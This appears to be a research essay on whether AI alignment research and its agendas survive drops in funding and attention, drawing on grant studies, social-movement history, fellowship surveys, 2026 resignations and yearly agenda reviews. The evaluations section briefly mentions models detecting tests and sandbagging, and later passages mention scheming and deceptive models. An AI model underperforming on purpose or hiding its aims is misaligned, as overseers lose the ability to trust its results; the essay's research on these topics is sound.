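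The study compares people in laboratories whose money came late with those in laboratories whose money came on time, before and after the old grant ran out, so any lasting differences between the two groups cancel out. Every grant was eventually renewed, so the study doesn't compare successful laboratories with failing ones. The table shows how much a funding gap changed the share of people with no earnings from work in the United States, averaged over the following five years.

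| Group | Change in share not working in the US (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Everyone in laboratories with one R01 | +3.0 |
| Doctoral students and postdocs | +6.1 |
| Technicians and other staff | +2.6 (less certain) |
| Faculty | +0.3 (no clear effect) |
| Everyone in laboratories with several R01s | −0.9 (no clear effect) |

In single-grant laboratories whose money came on time, the share of people not working in the US rose by about eight points between the year before the old grant expired and five years after. A late grant added another three points, making the rise nearly 40% larger.

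Few of those people seem to have come back, and the effect lasted at least five years. About half of the people whom a funding gap pushed out of work, and 70% of the trainees among them, were missing from the 2020 US census, which suggests that they had left the country. They could have continued their research abroad, but about 87% of those pushed out published less than before. People in laboratories whose funding was interrupted also left universities sooner, but within two years their counterparts had caught up.

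Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, apparently because laboratories couldn't cover even a month or two of salaries. One lead scientist told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had already started another job by the time the money arrived.

A second grant protected people almost completely, which is consistent with how groups with another large funder mostly carried on after FTX failed. The other results may apply less well to alignment. An AI researcher who loses a grant can usually find well-paid work, so the field would probably lose fewer people to unemployment and more to ordinary jobs at technology companies. Most of the biomedical trainees also stayed in work despite the funding gap.

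The grants that the US government cut short in 2025 are a harsher test, because those laboratories had no renewal on the way, and the losses could be larger. Researchers will have to wait until about 2030 to follow the people affected for as long as Tham and colleagues followed the people in their study.

### Professors stay, but their work changes

Faculty kept their jobs in that study, but a professor who keeps a job may still have to change subject. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) examines cuts to whole fields. It compares researchers who were already working in a narrow field when its federal funding temporarily fell by at least 40% with researchers whose fields had no such cut. The data cover about 18,000 people at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017.

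After a cut, a researcher's total funding fell by only 14%, partly because companies and other private funders gave more. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any. Publications fell by about 15%, entirely among faculty, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more highly cited. A researcher's chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents were generally of lower quality and more often belonged to a company.

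The researchers' contracts help explain this. Federal grants generally leave scientists free to publish or start a firm, while companies usually negotiate rights over the results. An earlier version of the study, *The Color of Money*, found that people with a larger share of federal funding were also more likely to stay in universities and less likely to join an established firm.

The number of alignment professors could therefore stay level while funding is low, even as they come to depend more on industry. A professor who loses a public grant on, say, the theory of debate between models might accept company money to make a chatbot more accurate. Patents matter little in alignment research, so the nearest equivalent to a patent would be a result the company keeps to itself.

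### How a small group can keep a cause alive

Attention can also return after a long absence, and then it matters whether anyone still knows how to do the work. The sociologist Verta Taylor developed the idea of abeyance in 1989 to explain how American feminism survived between periods of mass support. Women won the vote in 1920, but by the end of the Second World War the movement had little public support and faced a hostile press. When a new mass movement appeared in the 1960s, many people assumed it had started from nothing.

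Taylor found a link in the National Woman's Party, which had picketed the White House for the vote and then spent decades campaigning for a constitutional amendment on equal rights. By the 1950s it was tiny. Its members were mostly well-educated, fairly prosperous women who had joined when they were young. Many were close friends, and some lived together at the party's house in Washington. The members accepted strong direction from their leader, Alice Paul.

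This group passed on its members' ties to one another and to people in Congress, and a definite aim, the amendment, with practised ways of lobbying for it. It also kept alive the idea of being a feminist when few women wanted the name. In 1964 party members helped get a ban on sex discrimination into the Civil Rights Act, and in 1972 Congress passed their amendment, although too few states ratified it.

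The members' closeness kept them together but made it hard for others to join. The party recruited few young, working-class or black women, so its members grew older and its programme stayed narrow. A research group that survives this way may also keep its founders' view of the problem after the problem has changed.

Research also costs people with private incomes more than lobbying does. A theorist can continue part-time with a whiteboard if someone covers their living costs. But a researcher who studies the newest AI models needs access to them, and the researcher's knowledge goes out of date within a year or two.

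### Neural networks in their unpopular years

Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, are the obvious test of abeyance in science. They went out of fashion twice. Interest fell after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of simple networks. It recovered in the 1980s, after researchers popularised an effective way to train networks with several layers. By the early 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred other methods, which were easier to analyse and often worked better on the small datasets of the time.

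Public money for computer science was also getting scarcer in the United States. Babina and colleagues report that the defence research agency DARPA cut its funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million in 2004, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more of the research.

That same year CIFAR, the Canadian organisation that now supports some alignment projects, began a programme on neural computation led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. It cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Its members, including Yann LeCun of New York University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, met regularly to compare results that other specialists tended to ignore. They also popularised the name "deep learning", partly because "neural network" had a bad reputation.

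In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a new way to train networks with many layers. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the next best entry. Companies soon began hiring almost everyone who had these skills. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

This looks very much like Taylor's abeyance, but all three leaders had permanent university posts, so the programme didn't have to pay their salaries. It is therefore hard to tell how much the work's survival owed to their persistence and how much to their posts. Commercial use had also helped. In the 1990s, LeCun's networks read a good share of American bank cheques for AT&T.

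The revival also depended on two things the group hadn't made: far more labelled images than anyone had in 1990, and fast graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Without both, its members might have retired as respected professors whose approach few others had taken up.

Other people were just as persistent but had less luck. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand as millions of logical rules. He was still working on it when he died in 2023, and Cyc never became the basis of mainstream AI. Persistence can keep an idea available until somebody can test it properly, but it's poor evidence that the idea is right.

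### Where newcomers to alignment go

A small, committed group worked on alignment before ChatGPT. Joe Benton, a former Anthropic researcher, says in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that his manager, Evan Hubinger, had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made anyone rich. The subject hadn't yet had a surge of attention to recover from, so this period wasn't quite abeyance.

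Most people now in the field joined much later, many through short fellowships. The best documented of these is MATS, which pairs about 120 newcomers at a time with experienced mentors. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) covers its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 alumni who responded, 78% said they were working on alignment or the control of AI systems, some of them independently.

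Only 46% of the alumni replied, however. If none of the others were still in the field, the true figure would be 36%. If all of them were, it would be 90%. The true figure is probably in the upper half of that range, since some people rarely answer surveys. But people who have left the field have less reason to respond, so the 78% among those who replied is more likely too high than too low.

"In the field" is also hard to define. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who said they worked on AI capabilities. Two of them worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, at Anthropic, and one of those two also worked on alignment. Whether these people count as still in the field can depend on whether an interviewer asks if their employer is safety-minded or asks about their own work.

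A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that engaged and successful alumni were overrepresented, and treats the results as an upper limit. The results are also confusing. The text puts 50% to 80% or more at AI safety organisations, while the table gives 83% to 100% for each cohort. The table also puts all 18 members of one cohort at leading AI companies and 94% of them at safety organisations. Either the categories overlap heavily or something went wrong in the coding.

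*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoids the problem of unanswered surveys by looking up more than 600 people from nine fellowships. Its preliminary result is that around 80% were still working in AI safety. But that number includes current fellows, who have had no chance to leave, and it covers much more than alignment research because some of the fellowships were in policy and journalism. More than a tenth of the people had gone on to a second fellowship, which keeps them in the field for a few more months but doesn't show that they can get a lasting job.

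These figures come from a field that was mostly growing. The early MATS alumni lived through the collapse of FTX, but somebody who left the field in early 2023 and stopped reading emails from MATS would be missing from the 2024 survey. A better study would take everyone who started in 2021 or 2022, including people who never finished, and find out what each was doing at the end of every year.

### Leaving an employer and leaving the field

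Several departures in 2026 received far more publicity than the alumni surveys. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February that safety researchers had publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president.

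Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September was the most famous, but it did not take anyone out of alignment research. He had spent three years on pretraining, according to his statement, which Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he had decided to leave the industry altogether.

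Benton's departure got less attention but was more relevant to alignment. He left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he published his reasons, and planned to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems. Anthropic lost a safety researcher who stayed in the field. Such a move can still end a project, since Benton could take his skills to METR but not Anthropic's unreleased models or its computers.

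In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned publicly. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he complained that a fast-paced culture makes failures more likely. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

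Fast growth alone could produce that, even without high turnover. If a company's staff doubles every year and nobody leaves, only about 9% will have been there for more than three and a half years. Whatever the cause, the lack of long-serving staff is a problem because few people remember why the company adopted a particular test or what went wrong last time.

Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

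Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) is a Chinese account of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of leading AI companies. Money and attention were both plentiful when they left, so their departures can't show what researchers do in a downturn. They had known about the dangers when they joined, but the article concludes that they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Several had moved into independent auditing or public campaigning.

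Departures can raise political attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public interest in AI risk surged after Coxon's statement, and that calls for a slowdown from the companies' own chief executives added to it. The boom may also have made it easier to quit. An employee whose shares have risen tenfold can afford a year without a salary, but might feel much less free to leave after a crash.

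Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said and kept their jobs. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Only a handful of people have resigned as publicly as Coxon did.

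### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

Bengio kept working on neural networks when they were unpopular, but on 8 October 2026 he urged others to leave the companies that now sell them. Bengio (2026) argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of releasing the next model. He also rejects each company's claim that it must win because its rivals would behave worse.

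Bengio offers researchers an alternative employer in LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 to try to build AI that is safe by design. He says the Canadian and German governments have committed more than $200 million to it. He has an interest in recruiting, but the offer also matters for the field's survival, because a fall in AI share prices wouldn't directly remove taxpayer funding.

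Bengio concedes that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, and doesn't condemn those who stay. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped, because they think less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. If they are wrong and a company could easily hire an equally careful replacement, a researcher who moved to METR or LawZero would add to the field's total effort. But if the company left the post empty or filled it with someone who asked fewer questions, outside research would gain a researcher and safety work on the most capable models would lose one.

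Independence also matters more in some jobs than in others. An auditor is more credible outside the company. Someone trying to change how a new model learns has to work where that model is trained, unless outsiders build competitive models of their own, as LawZero hopes to do.

Universities could take some of the people who leave, but most of the movement has been from universities to companies. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that companies are drawing away professors and students, and with them the expertise society needs to govern what the companies build. A professor who joins a company also stops training students, which leaves fewer new researchers, though the shortage may not show for five years.

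### If AI does more of the research

Retention may matter less if AI systems can do the work of people who leave. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and covers all of the company's research, not just alignment.

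Suppose a laboratory's people and its AI systems each lead part of the research. As a first approximation, the part that people lead depends only on the number of researchers, and the part that AI leads only on computing power. The table shows how much research the laboratory would lose if it halved either one.

| Share of research that AI leads | Loss from halving the researchers | Loss from halving the computing power |
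|---|---|---|
| 26% | 37% | 13% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 80% | 10% | 40% |

On these assumptions, computing power becomes more important than retention once AI leads more than half of the research. Both assumptions are too simple. Researchers need computing power for their own experiments, so cutting it would do more harm than the table shows. And if people must choose the questions and check the results, losing half of the researchers could also halve the work that AI leads. According to Huxiu, Coxon said researchers still had to supply AI with ideas and direction, though he expected this to change.

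People will probably need to check research for longer in alignment than in most subjects. An engineer can find out whether AI-written code runs faster by running it. It's harder to know whether an AI system's proof of its own good behaviour covers the behaviour that matters. Marks says researchers still have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A team that has lost its experienced people might produce more papers than ever but be unable to tell which were wrong.

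Greater reliance on computing power would also make abeyance harder. A committed researcher may accept half pay for a year or live on savings, but a cloud provider will still charge full price. Falling prices could offset this, since a group of five might eventually afford as much automated research as a large company can buy today. The group would still need people with enough experience to direct that research. Newcomers usually get that experience by doing the routine work that AI systems take over first, and students and postdocs were already the most likely to leave when a grant came late.

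## Which alignment agendas have lasted since 2022, and why?

Researchers who stay in the field often change what they work on, so an agenda can end even if nobody leaves. The best record of the agendas is a yearly survey by Arb Research. It began in November 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* and continued with *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. The third edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, covers the year to the end of November 2025.

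Earlier agendas had not lasted long. The 2023 review says that the live agendas had "changed completely" since its lead author entered the field about five years before. He suspected that "a couple" of the agendas on his own list would still be around in 2028.

### How far to trust the surveys

Each review is an annotated index. A typical entry describes an agenda and lists its funders, some of its people and papers, and a guess at how many staff it has. In 2023 the authors included anything they had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on, and warned that they had probably made more than ten mistakes. In 2024 they spent about an hour on each entry and also searched conferences and paper archives for work by people who don't post on the field's own forums. In 2025 they spent about two hours on each entry. Software collected more than 3,000 links, a language model filtered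 them, and people went through the results by hand. According to *Methodology*, a page on the survey's website, the authors also asked 50 researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

The three reviews contain about 200, 300 and 800 links, but much of that increase must come from better searching, because the field grew far more slowly over those two years. Arb Research puts its growth at around 20% a year, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff grew from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, which is 26% a year. At those rates, a list of 200 links would have reached roughly 290 to 320 by 2025. Papers have multiplied faster than people, which accounts for some of the other 500 or so links.

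The staff estimates are also hard to compare. The estimate for everyday training methods was about 1,000 people in the first two reviews and more than 500 in the third. AI companies were growing fast in those years, so the lower figure probably reflects a change in the guess more than a change in the teams. Funding figures exist for only part of the period. The 2024 review listed publicly announced funding for many agendas, ranging from over $10 million for formal guarantees to "$1500" or more for one line of work on learning what people want. The next review dropped these figures.

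Each review also has a "graveyard" of inactive work. In the 2023 list, 11 of the 17 entries point to a successor or to related work that was still going, though *Appendices to the live agendas*, which reprints the list, describes its contents as "ideas which seem to be dead". Iterated amplification, for example, had turned into work on models that criticise each other's answers. Peters and Hogwood found a similar pattern in the American government, where replacement was more common than abolition.

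One of the 17, debate between models, was still active. The 2023 list marks it as renamed, but another section of the same review mentions a new DeepMind paper on debate. Two years later, debate had an entry under its own name, with researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

The opposite mistake, overlooking an agenda that has ended, is harder to spot because small agendas can end without anyone announcing it. The graveyard in the 2025 review has only two entries: about half of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, and the "science of evals", or research on how to make tests of AI trustworthy. Some smaller lines disappeared without being listed there. In 2023 about three people were working on "question-answer counterfactual intervals", an attempt to define an AI's goal entirely in formal mathematics. The 2025 review lists it as neither active nor inactive.

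### Seven agendas, two years apart

The table compares the first and latest reviews. The fates are judgements based on those reviews and on the history of the organisations involved.

| Agenda | In 2023 | In the latest review | Estimated staff, 2023 and 2025 | Main payers | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Standard practice at AI companies | The same | About 1,000; over 500 | AI companies | Maintenance |
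| Mechanistic interpretability | Complete reverse-engineering is the main ambition | Split between reverse-engineering and practical tools | About 80; 100–200 on reverse-engineering alone | AI companies, Coefficient Giving, universities | Maintenance, with a change of aim |
| Evaluations | A few specialist groups | Twelve separate lines of work | About 60; over 100 on tests of ability alone | AI companies, governments, donors | Maintenance |
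| Scalable oversight | The large companies' main bet | Smaller, scattered teams | About 30 at OpenAI alone; 2–20 on weaker models supervising stronger ones | AI companies, British government | Succession |
| Safeguards against misuse | A research idea with few people behind it | Routine at most large companies | Unknown; over 100 | AI companies | Maintenance |
| Agent foundations | One institute and scattered individuals | Scattered individuals and small groups | A handful on each line in both years | Donors, British government | Termination at the institute, maintenance elsewhere |
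| Formal guarantees | New, with British money on the way | Larger, but with few published results | About 6; 10–100 | British government, donors | Maintenance |

The two staff figures in each row often cover different things, because Arb Research kept splitting its categories. The figures in the safeguards row are probably too low, since the reviews deliberately leave out most work on misuse.

None of the seven agendas ended outright, so the table can't show what makes an agenda end. Differences in growth between the agendas, and what happened to smaller lines of research within them, are more informative. The period also limits the evidence, because the first review appeared a year after FTX collapsed, too late to record anything that the collapse ended, and funding for the field mostly rose afterwards. The reviews do cover most of 2025, when political attention was low.

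### Interpretability lowers its sights

In 2023 the most ambitious interpretability researchers wanted a complete account of a model's algorithms. They hoped to automatically find every circuit (a group of components that does one job). They would then work out whether the model would do anything bad, and edit or delete it if so.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which is one obstacle to understanding a model from its components. In 2024 many researchers were working on sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features". Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. According to the 2024 review, most people working upwards from a model's components had by then stopped aiming for a full reconstruction and instead wanted an account good enough to reveal deception.

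In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier that reads the same internal activity, did better. The team published the negative result and gave the autoencoders lower priority. Later that year Neel Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind argued for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers start from a specific safety problem, use lightweight tools such as probes, and check whether the tools help on a measurable substitute task. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* contrasts this approach with "complete mechanistic reverse-engineering".

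Most of the field did not switch to pragmatic interpretability at once. The 2025 review lists 44 works on sparse autoencoders and related methods, 33 on reverse-engineering and only three on pragmatic interpretability. But that label was new, and plenty of practical work appears under other headings, including 37 entries on lie detectors, monitors for particular concepts and methods for steering a model through its internal activity. Some papers are listed twice among those 37.

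DeepMind's team changed direction because an experiment produced a disappointing result, not because of money or political attention. Funding for the field was growing at the time. The change probably helps interpretability research survive a downturn, since engineers can immediately use a detector that needs little compute. But if a future model deceives people in a way that the substitute tasks didn't cover, researchers may need the deeper understanding that fewer of them are now pursuing.

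### Agent foundations loses its institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was for years the main home of agent foundations research. At the beginning of 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of research. Its leaders had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they saw more hope in persuading governments to stop the development of dangerous systems.

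Later that year, MIRI said it was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before". It had set up one team to study the technical side of regulation and another for communications, and was doing some work in Washington within the legal limits on American charities. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI (2025) cited the regulation team and a book for the general public as recent achievements. It advised donors who wanted to fund a specific, known product to give MIRI less money.

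That is honest advice, and it shows that an organisation's survival may do little to keep a research agenda going. A donor who gave to MIRI every year from 2015 to 2025 would have funded mathematics at first and a book campaign by the end, without making any new decision.

A surge of political attention can draw people away from an obscure agenda as well as towards it. MIRI turned away from research soon after such a surge, partly because the attention made policy look more promising. That timing is the opposite of what one would expect if agendas die from neglect. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, also shifted towards policy, making AI governance its top recommendation after technical safety had held that place for four years.

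Some of the theoretical work continued elsewhere. The 2025 review lists Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, who had both worked at MIRI for years, as active researchers. Alex Altair runs a fellowship for newcomers to agent foundations, so a few new people still take up the agenda.

The clearest survivor is Vanessa Kosoy's "learning-theoretic agenda", which aims at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems. In 2023 about two people worked on it, with money from MIRI and three other sources. In 2025 there were about three, and none of the 2023 funders was still listed. The new funders were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving, the UK AI Security Institute and ARIA, a research agency that Parliament created by law in 2022. The agenda's publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024 totaled $123,000. Because it needs so little money, it can survive on one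 small grant at a time, as long as Kosoy keeps looking for new ones.

### Evaluations multiply

In 2023 Arb Research counted 13 people working on evaluations at ARC Evals (now METR) and about 50 elsewhere. It estimated their resources at about $20 million, excluding the new government institutes. By 2025 evaluations had their own top-level section in the review, with 183 entries under 12 headings. The minimum staff estimates for those headings total about 360, though many people must be counted more than once.

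*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 34 papers on tests of what models can do and 13 on tests of how well they act on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot exercise, despite competing for the same customers.

Governments and companies have obvious reasons to pay for tests, but the agenda has also grown because flaws in the tests have so far created more work for the people who build them. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so researchers built tests of whether models can tell, which account for 11 of the papers. Another nine are about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could.

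Some of that work is necessary, but it makes growth a poor sign of progress. One Arb Research review gave evaluations their own section but put the science of evals in its "graveyard", with a link to a possible exception. A year earlier, Arb had called evaluations "arguably not itself safety work but a useful input" and predicted that tests with public questions would soon mean little because companies would train on them. Evaluations could continue for decades without producing much useful information, as the BioWatch detectors have.

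Official interest has continued. The priorities that Casper and Mindermann published in July 2026 open with a chapter on risk assessment, which has separate sections on system evaluation, loss of control and secure testing facilities.

### Which of the four explanations fits?

Institutional anchoring explains formal guarantees better than it explains the other agendas. In 2023 formal guarantees had about six people and the prospect of very roughly £50 million, mostly from the British state through ARIA. Two years later it had at least ten people and possibly many more. But anchoring can't explain why interpretability grew to well over a hundred people with no law or agency behind it. It also doesn't explain what happened to agent foundations, which lost the only institute devoted to it because the institute's own leaders changed their minds.

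The second explanation is that agendas last when they have uses beyond the original problem. This broadly fits the table, since training methods and safeguards both improve ordinary products and both have large staffs. Conjecture, a London company that wanted to build AI out of steps resembling human reasoning, is harder to explain this way. Its idea had a commercial use and private investors, and about 11 people worked on it in 2023. By 2025 the company was still active, but Arb Research knew of no public technical results from the idea. Kosoy's agenda has no outside use, but in the record it lasted longer than Conjecture's.

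Company demand is the best guide to which agendas are large, though it is modest and hard to separate from outside uses, because the main outside users are AI companies. In late 2025, Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at the most safety-minded of five large companies and less than 1% at the least safety-minded. Demand doesn't explain why OpenAI closed its Superalignment team while the company was booming. It is also hard to explain the growth of developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a model during training, by company demand. Its main group, Timaeus, had about ten people in 2023 and kept growing on money from small donors, with no AI company among its listed funders.

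Some very small agendas may have lasted almost entirely because their researchers stayed with them. Steven Byrnes studies how the brain produces social instincts, in the hope of building something similar into AI. He appears in all three reviews with the same funder, the Astera Institute. Geoffrey Irving worked on debate in 2023 and was still working on it in 2025, by then at the UK AI Security Institute.

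But researchers can stay in the field while dropping an agenda. Alex Turner spent 2023 on shard theory, the idea that a model's behaviour comes from many competing influences rather than one goal. By 2025 he was at Google DeepMind, working on steering models and on how stories about AI in the training data affect them. Redwood Research gave up an early project on training models to avoid harmful output, and apparently its interpretability work as well, then created AI control with some of the same people. Control had about nine staff in 2024. A year later the estimate was 5 to 50, and researchers at three AI companies and the British institute had joined the work.

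Evaluations also fit this explanation badly. The agenda grew far too fast for its founders to have supplied most of the staff.

Company demand therefore explains much of an agenda's size, and committed individuals largely explain why some tiny agendas still exist. The second finding is less certain because the reviews are much more likely to include committed people who continued their work than those who gave up.

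### When the models change or the results disappoint

In all four explanations, an agenda ends because it loses support. Researchers may also drop an agenda because it no longer makes sense, and several entries in the graveyard seem to have ended this way.

"Oracle AI" was a proposal to build systems that only answer questions. By 2023 it no longer needed a separate agenda. Arb Research wrote that year that it was not so much dead as absorbed, because nearly every language model fitted the description.

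Impact measures are penalties that discourage an AI agent from changing its surroundings more than a task requires. Researchers developed them mainly for agents that learned by trial and error in simple simulated worlds, and most of the field turned to other work when language models became dominant. Then companies began to use much more trial-and-error learning to train models that reason, which made research on the safety of such learning useful again. By 2025 it had its own entry, with an estimated 20 to 70 staff and 11 papers.

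Monitoring models' written reasoning depends even more on how models work. In 2023 it was a small project at Anthropic, and by 2025 it had an estimated 10 to 100 staff and 17 papers. It works only while models write out their reasoning in words people can follow, and while those words reflect how the models reach their answers. If developers found it cheaper to build models that reason in some other form, the agenda could end even if budgets were at a record high.

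Agendas can also end because they succeed. Logical inductors, a method that MIRI researchers published in 2016 for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, are no longer an active research agenda, partly because the method answered much of the original question.

This rival explanation accounts better than the other four for why a particular line ended when it did. DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after a negative test result, and MIRI's leaders lost hope in research after years of slow progress. It explains less about how large an agenda becomes. It is also too easy to apply in hindsight, since almost any abandoned project has had some disappointing result. Other groups still produced dozens of papers on sparse autoencoders in the same year as DeepMind's negative result.

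Whether an agenda's results are good enough to keep its funding also depends on how much money funders have. After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy raised its standards and compared past grants with one another. An agenda with mediocre results can continue for years when funders have money to spare, and lose its grant as soon as they don't. Someone who looked only at the renewal decision would blame the results and miss the effect of the smaller budget.

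### If attention and money fell together

Alignment research has never clearly been through a period when both attention and money were low. Suppose AI shares lost most of their value, the main donors cut their grants in half, and governments and journalists paid little attention to AI's dangers for three years. The table gives a rough chance that each agenda would still have at least half its present researchers at the end of that period. These estimates are judgements based on the record above and the history of other fields, and nobody has a model that could produce them.

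| Agenda | Chance of keeping half its researchers | What would probably remain | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 90% | Work on current products | High |
| Safeguards against misuse | 85% | Defences against attacks that customers notice | High |
| Evaluations | 70% | Tests that laws and buyers require | Moderate |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 55% | Practical tools in companies, theory in universities | Moderate |
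| Formal guarantees | 40% | Methods for proving that software is correct | Low |
| Scalable oversight | 35% | A few people at companies, universities and the British institute | Low |
| Agent foundations | 35% | A handful of people on small grants or savings | Low |

A company that is short of money still needs a chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't help criminals. Research on training methods and safeguards is therefore fairly safe from cuts, but it could narrow considerably. For example, a team might keep all its people and stop studying whether its methods will work on much more capable systems.

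Several kinds of funder support evaluations, and European law requires companies to test their most capable models. The weak point is philanthropic funding. Coefficient Giving, under its current or former name, is listed as a funder of eight of the 12 kinds of evaluation in the 2025 review, and of at least 26 of the review's roughly 70 agendas overall. A regulator can explain tests for dangerous knowledge to a minister in one sentence, so they would probably outlast tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims.

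Interpretability may or may not survive a downturn in political attention. Universities can study small models cheaply, and some companies now use interpretability tools. But a large share of the people working on it are employed by companies that could move them to product teams within a week. It would be more likely to survive if more companies came to depend on it when deciding whether to release a model.

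The methods behind formal guarantees can also prove that ordinary software is free of certain errors, which banks and aircraft makers will want whatever happens to AI shares. The more ambitious goal, a proof that an AI system will act safely in the world, has no comparable customer. When ARIA's money runs out, many of the researchers could leave alignment and continue working on formal methods.

Scalable oversight is the most worrying of these agendas, because people will need it most when models can do work that nobody can check. The large companies were enthusiastic about it in 2023 but lost much of that enthusiasm within two years, even without a downturn in political attention. But a company might suddenly need these methods if customers began to catch mistakes in work too difficult for its own staff to check.

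Agent foundations would probably lose half its paid researchers in a downturn, but it is also the agenda most likely to survive as an idea. There is at least a 90% chance that somebody would still be publishing on it after a three-year downturn, because the work needs no laboratory and its remaining researchers have already stayed on after their main institution left.

### Where anthrax and climate stop being a guide

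Biodefence and climate research show what happens to budgets when attention fades, but alignment has different funders. The US government paid for most biodefence research and had no commercial interest in anthrax. American climate research also ran mainly on public money, though oil companies paid for some of Charles David Keeling's early work. AI companies build the systems that alignment researchers worry about and also employ a large share of those researchers.

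A downturn could reduce the danger from AI along with the research, whereas carbon dioxide kept accumulating when Congress lost interest in it. If AI companies ran short of money, they would train fewer large models, and alignment researchers might have more time to catch up. But people could still use the models that companies had already released for download, and a firm trying to avoid bankruptcy might take more risks with its next model.

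Alignment results also go out of date, unlike climate measurements. Keeling's readings from 1958 are more valuable now than when he took them, and anthrax is the same bacterium it was in 2001. But a careful study of a 2023 language model may be of little use for understanding a 2026 model. A five-year stop would leave a gap in a climate programme's record, but it could force an interpretability group to start again.

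The largest difference is time. Biodefence budgets declined over six years, from 2006 to 2012, and neural networks were out of fashion for longer. In late 2025 the third review collected statements from the leaders of large AI companies about when AI could do all AI research and development. One company's leaders expected this by the middle of 2027, another's by March 2028, and a third's between 2028 and 2035. If the earlier dates are right, a funding trough that began in 2027 could cover the whole period in which alignment research mattered most, and a small group that kept an agenda alive until attention returned in the 2030s would be too late.

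But a long downturn in attention is also much more likely if those forecasts are wrong. Investors and politicians would hardly lose interest in AI in the year it learned to do its own research. They might well lose interest after several years of disappointing progress, and researchers would then have more time than the forecasts imply. Ten-year posts and cheap, long-term theory work are most valuable if AI progress slows. If it doesn't, researchers mainly need to avoid losing even a single year, and cash reserves or guaranteed computing power would help them more than professorships.
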